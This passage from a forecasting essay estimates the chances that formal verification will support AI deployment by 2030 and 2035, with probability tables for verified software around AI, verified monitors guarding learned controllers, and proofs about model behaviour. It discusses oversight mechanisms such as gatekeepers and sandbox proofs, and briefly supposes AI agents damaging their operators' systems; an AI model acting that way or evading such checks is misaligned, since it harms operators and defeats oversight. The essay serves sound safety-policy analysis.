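Those samples would still have to resemble real use. They would also give a failure rate per image, whereas the proposal's example for automatic braking sets its limit per hour, and a camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour. Testing random changes also shows little about how the network would perform against an attacker who searches for the worst one. Even so, a regulator who wants a number for a large network can get one this way now, but not from a proof. Statistical certification therefore competes seriously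 with formal verification, much as ordinary testing has.

### Separate events, separate reference classes

"Verification matters for AI" could mean at least four things, and they have very different probabilities.

For verified software around AI systems, the event to forecast is that a large operator gives AI agents access it would otherwise withhold and publicly cites a machine-checked proof as a reason. The mere presence of a proof would be too easy a criterion, because browsers already use verified cryptography to reach AI services. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes an example of the technology, a prototype in which a language model must prove that its code cannot access files outside the permitted folders. A stricter version of the event requires an authority to approve such software based on a proof. Conventional software is the right reference class for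 both versions, because the proof is about ordinary code even if an AI system uses it.

**An approved monitor for a narrow AI controller.** In this case, an authority accepts a product with a learned controller because a formally verified monitor guards it. The reference class for this forecast is the monitors in the record. A gatekeeper that checks proposed actions on an electricity grid would belong in this category, even if a general-purpose model proposed them.

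One event to forecast is an authority giving certification credit for a proof about the network itself in a narrow learned controller. The natural reference class, learned controllers, has no successes, so the calculation starts from the success rate of conventional methods and adjusts it downwards.

**A proof about a general model's behaviour**
In this case, an authority or a major developer would rely on a proof that a general-purpose model can do only limited harm in open-ended use. This has no close precedent. The learned group is the nearest class, but even its methods had a specification.

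### Working out the probabilities

The third event has the most data behind it. Four methods in the record could bring it about. For each, the timetable of conventional methods gives the chance of certified deployment by a certain age, provided it has not happened yet. Proofs about a network's outputs are 16 years old, an age at which 78.75% of conventional methods were still undeployed. At 20 years the figure was 67.5%, so the chance of deployment by the end of 2030 is

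1 − 67.5/78.75 = 14%.

| Method | Age in 2026 | Deployed by end of 2030 | Deployed by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of properties of a network's outputs | 16 | 14% | 29% |
| Closed-loop proof | 7 | 10% | 21% |
| Proof that a corrected network matches its table | 5 | 0% | 21% |
| Bound on error over all inputs | 1 | 0% | 10% |
| At least one, if independent | | 23% | 60% |

These figures are too high because the record leaves out many failures. The earlier correction reduced the conventional success rate from 64% to 26%, a factor of about 0.4. Applying that factor to the yearly rate gives 10% by 2030 (1 − 0.77^0.4) and 31% by 2035 (1 − 0.40^0.4).

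AI might double the rate by speeding up research and engineering. But manufacturers can often use the original table, test a small network exhaustively or offer statistics instead, and aviation authorities keep networks out of the most critical functions. Multiplying the rate by 2 for the speedup and by 0.4 for these alternatives and restrictions gives a forecast of 8% by 2030 and 25% by 2035.

Monitors have had one deployment in 62 method-years. At that rate, four unfinished methods would produce an average of 0.26 deployments over the next four years, or 0.10 after the same correction. The corrected figure over nine years is 0.23. The true rate is probably higher because railways offer an easier route to approval. If an operator let a learned controller drive the trains on a line like Paris Metro Line 14, existing proofs about the software that guards it could support its approval, and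 the rail standard's advice against machine learning would not apply to driving software below SIL 1. Tripling the corrected rate to account for this gives a 27% chance of at least one deployment by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2035.

Approved software around AI could rely on any of five conventional methods: program proof, separation proofs, kernel proofs, verified compilers and proofs of no run-time errors. At two deployments per 100 method-years, the chance of at least one deployment is 33% in four years and 59% in nine. The correction for missing failures is unnecessary here, since three of the five methods already have a certified deployment and a second approval should be no harder than the first. Proofs that take less work raise the estimate, and the requirement that the software serve an AI system lowers it by an assumed equal amount.

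Formal methods can reach products faster when they don't need approval. Verified cryptography reached an ordinary product in about one year, CompCert in 11 and seL4 in at most 15, so one of the three arrived within four years. If three serious projects each have a one-in-three chance of doing the same, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70%. Three is probably a low count given current interest in the subject, but requiring a public statement makes the event less likely.

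For general models, the calculation is barely more than a guess. The guaranteed safe AI proposal will be 11 years old in 2035. By that age, 10% of conventional methods had succeeded, or 4% after the correction. Dividing the 4% by four for the missing specification and multiplying by three for very fast AI progress gives a 3% chance of success by 2035. The timetable gives no chance by 2030, but the forecast is 0.5% to allow for a surprise.

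| Event | By end of 2030 | Range | By end of 2035 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified software around AI, in use | 70% | 45–90% | 90% | 70–98% |
| Verified software around AI, approved | 35% | 15–60% | 60% | 30–85% |
| Approved monitor for a narrow controller | 25% | 8–50% | 50% | 20–80% |
| Proof about a narrow learned controller | 8% | 2–20% | 25% | 10–50% |
| Proof about a general model's behaviour | 0.5% | 0.1–2% | 3% | 0.5–10% |

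The ranges are judgements about how far other reasonable choices could move each estimate. The estimates for monitors and learned controllers are most sensitive to the correction for missing failures.

### When no authority asks for a proof

No certification regime requires proofs for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Bounding the Black Box* compares the main European, Chinese and American rules and finds that none even defines acceptable risk in measurable terms.

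For software around AI, this absence probably speeds up adoption, as it did for verified cryptography in browsers. An AI company that fears model theft or damage by its own agents has good reason to install a verified firewall, and can do so as soon as the software works.

A proof about a model's behaviour is different because the developer would pay for it and accept any loss of usefulness, while much of the benefit would go to other people. Few companies would do that unless required to. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes making artificial general intelligence illegal without quantitative safety bounds, by analogy with the rules for new drugs. But drug companies meet those rules with clinical trials, which are statistical. A similar law for AI would probably create demand for statistical certificates first, unless it required proofs. Even that requirement might not last if suppliers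 found it too hard to meet, since the British defence ministry tried requiring formal methods in the 1990s and later gave up.

### Will proofs arrive in time?

In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro base their plans partly on a 2024 forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who considered human-level AI likely by 2027 and superhuman AI likely in 2028 or 2029. The yearly rates behind the table give these probabilities by the end of 2029: about 60% for verified software in use, 28% for approved software, 19% for an approved monitor and 6% for a proof about a narrow controller. On Aschenbrenner's timetable, society would have to manage the first superhuman systems almost entirely by means other than formal verification.

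If such systems did not arrive until 2040, the chance of an approved monitor by then would be about two in three. The chance would still be only 36% for a proof about a narrow controller and about 5% for a proof about a general model.

Faster AI progress would only partly solve this, because standards and approval have typically taken about five years. A method that started that process in 2027 would finish in 2032 unless the committees and authorities also became faster. Goldhaber and Omohundro therefore recommend preparing specifications and designs now, so that stronger AI can quickly fill in the proofs. That makes sense, since writing specifications has become the slower part of the work.

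### Observations that should move the forecast

| Observation | Suggested change |
|---|---|
| An authority accepts a proof checker such as Lean or Isabelle for certification credit | Approved software by 2030 rises from 35% to about 50% |
| Attackers in ARIA's programme repeatedly defeat proved components through gaps in their specifications | Verified software in use by 2030 falls from 70% to about 50% |
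| A railway applies for approval of a learned driving system behind proved train protection | Approved monitor by 2030 rises from 25% to about 50% |
| The aviation standard ED-324 appears and a first product with a neural network gains approval by 2028 | Proof about a narrow controller by 2035 rises from 25% to about 35% |
| An aviation authority accepts statistical certificates in place of proofs | The same estimate falls to about 15% |
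| A sound tool proves a useful property over the whole operating range of a large image network | The same estimate rises to about 40% |
| A developer publishes a formal specification of harm for a general model, and outside experts fail to find serious gaps for a year | Proof about a general model by 2035 rises from 3% to about 10% |

A bet on physical systems also ends in December 2026. Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested designing a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. In the comments on their article, Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 from someone who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal that nobody would produce a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of that month. The co-author later put the chance of success below 10%, because the projects that might have led to such a lock had not started. A missed deadline should hardly change the forecast,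 since it would mainly confirm that nobody made a serious attempt. A verified lock that experts then failed to pick would be much stronger evidence, because it would show that a proof can hold even when people look for whatever the physical model left out.
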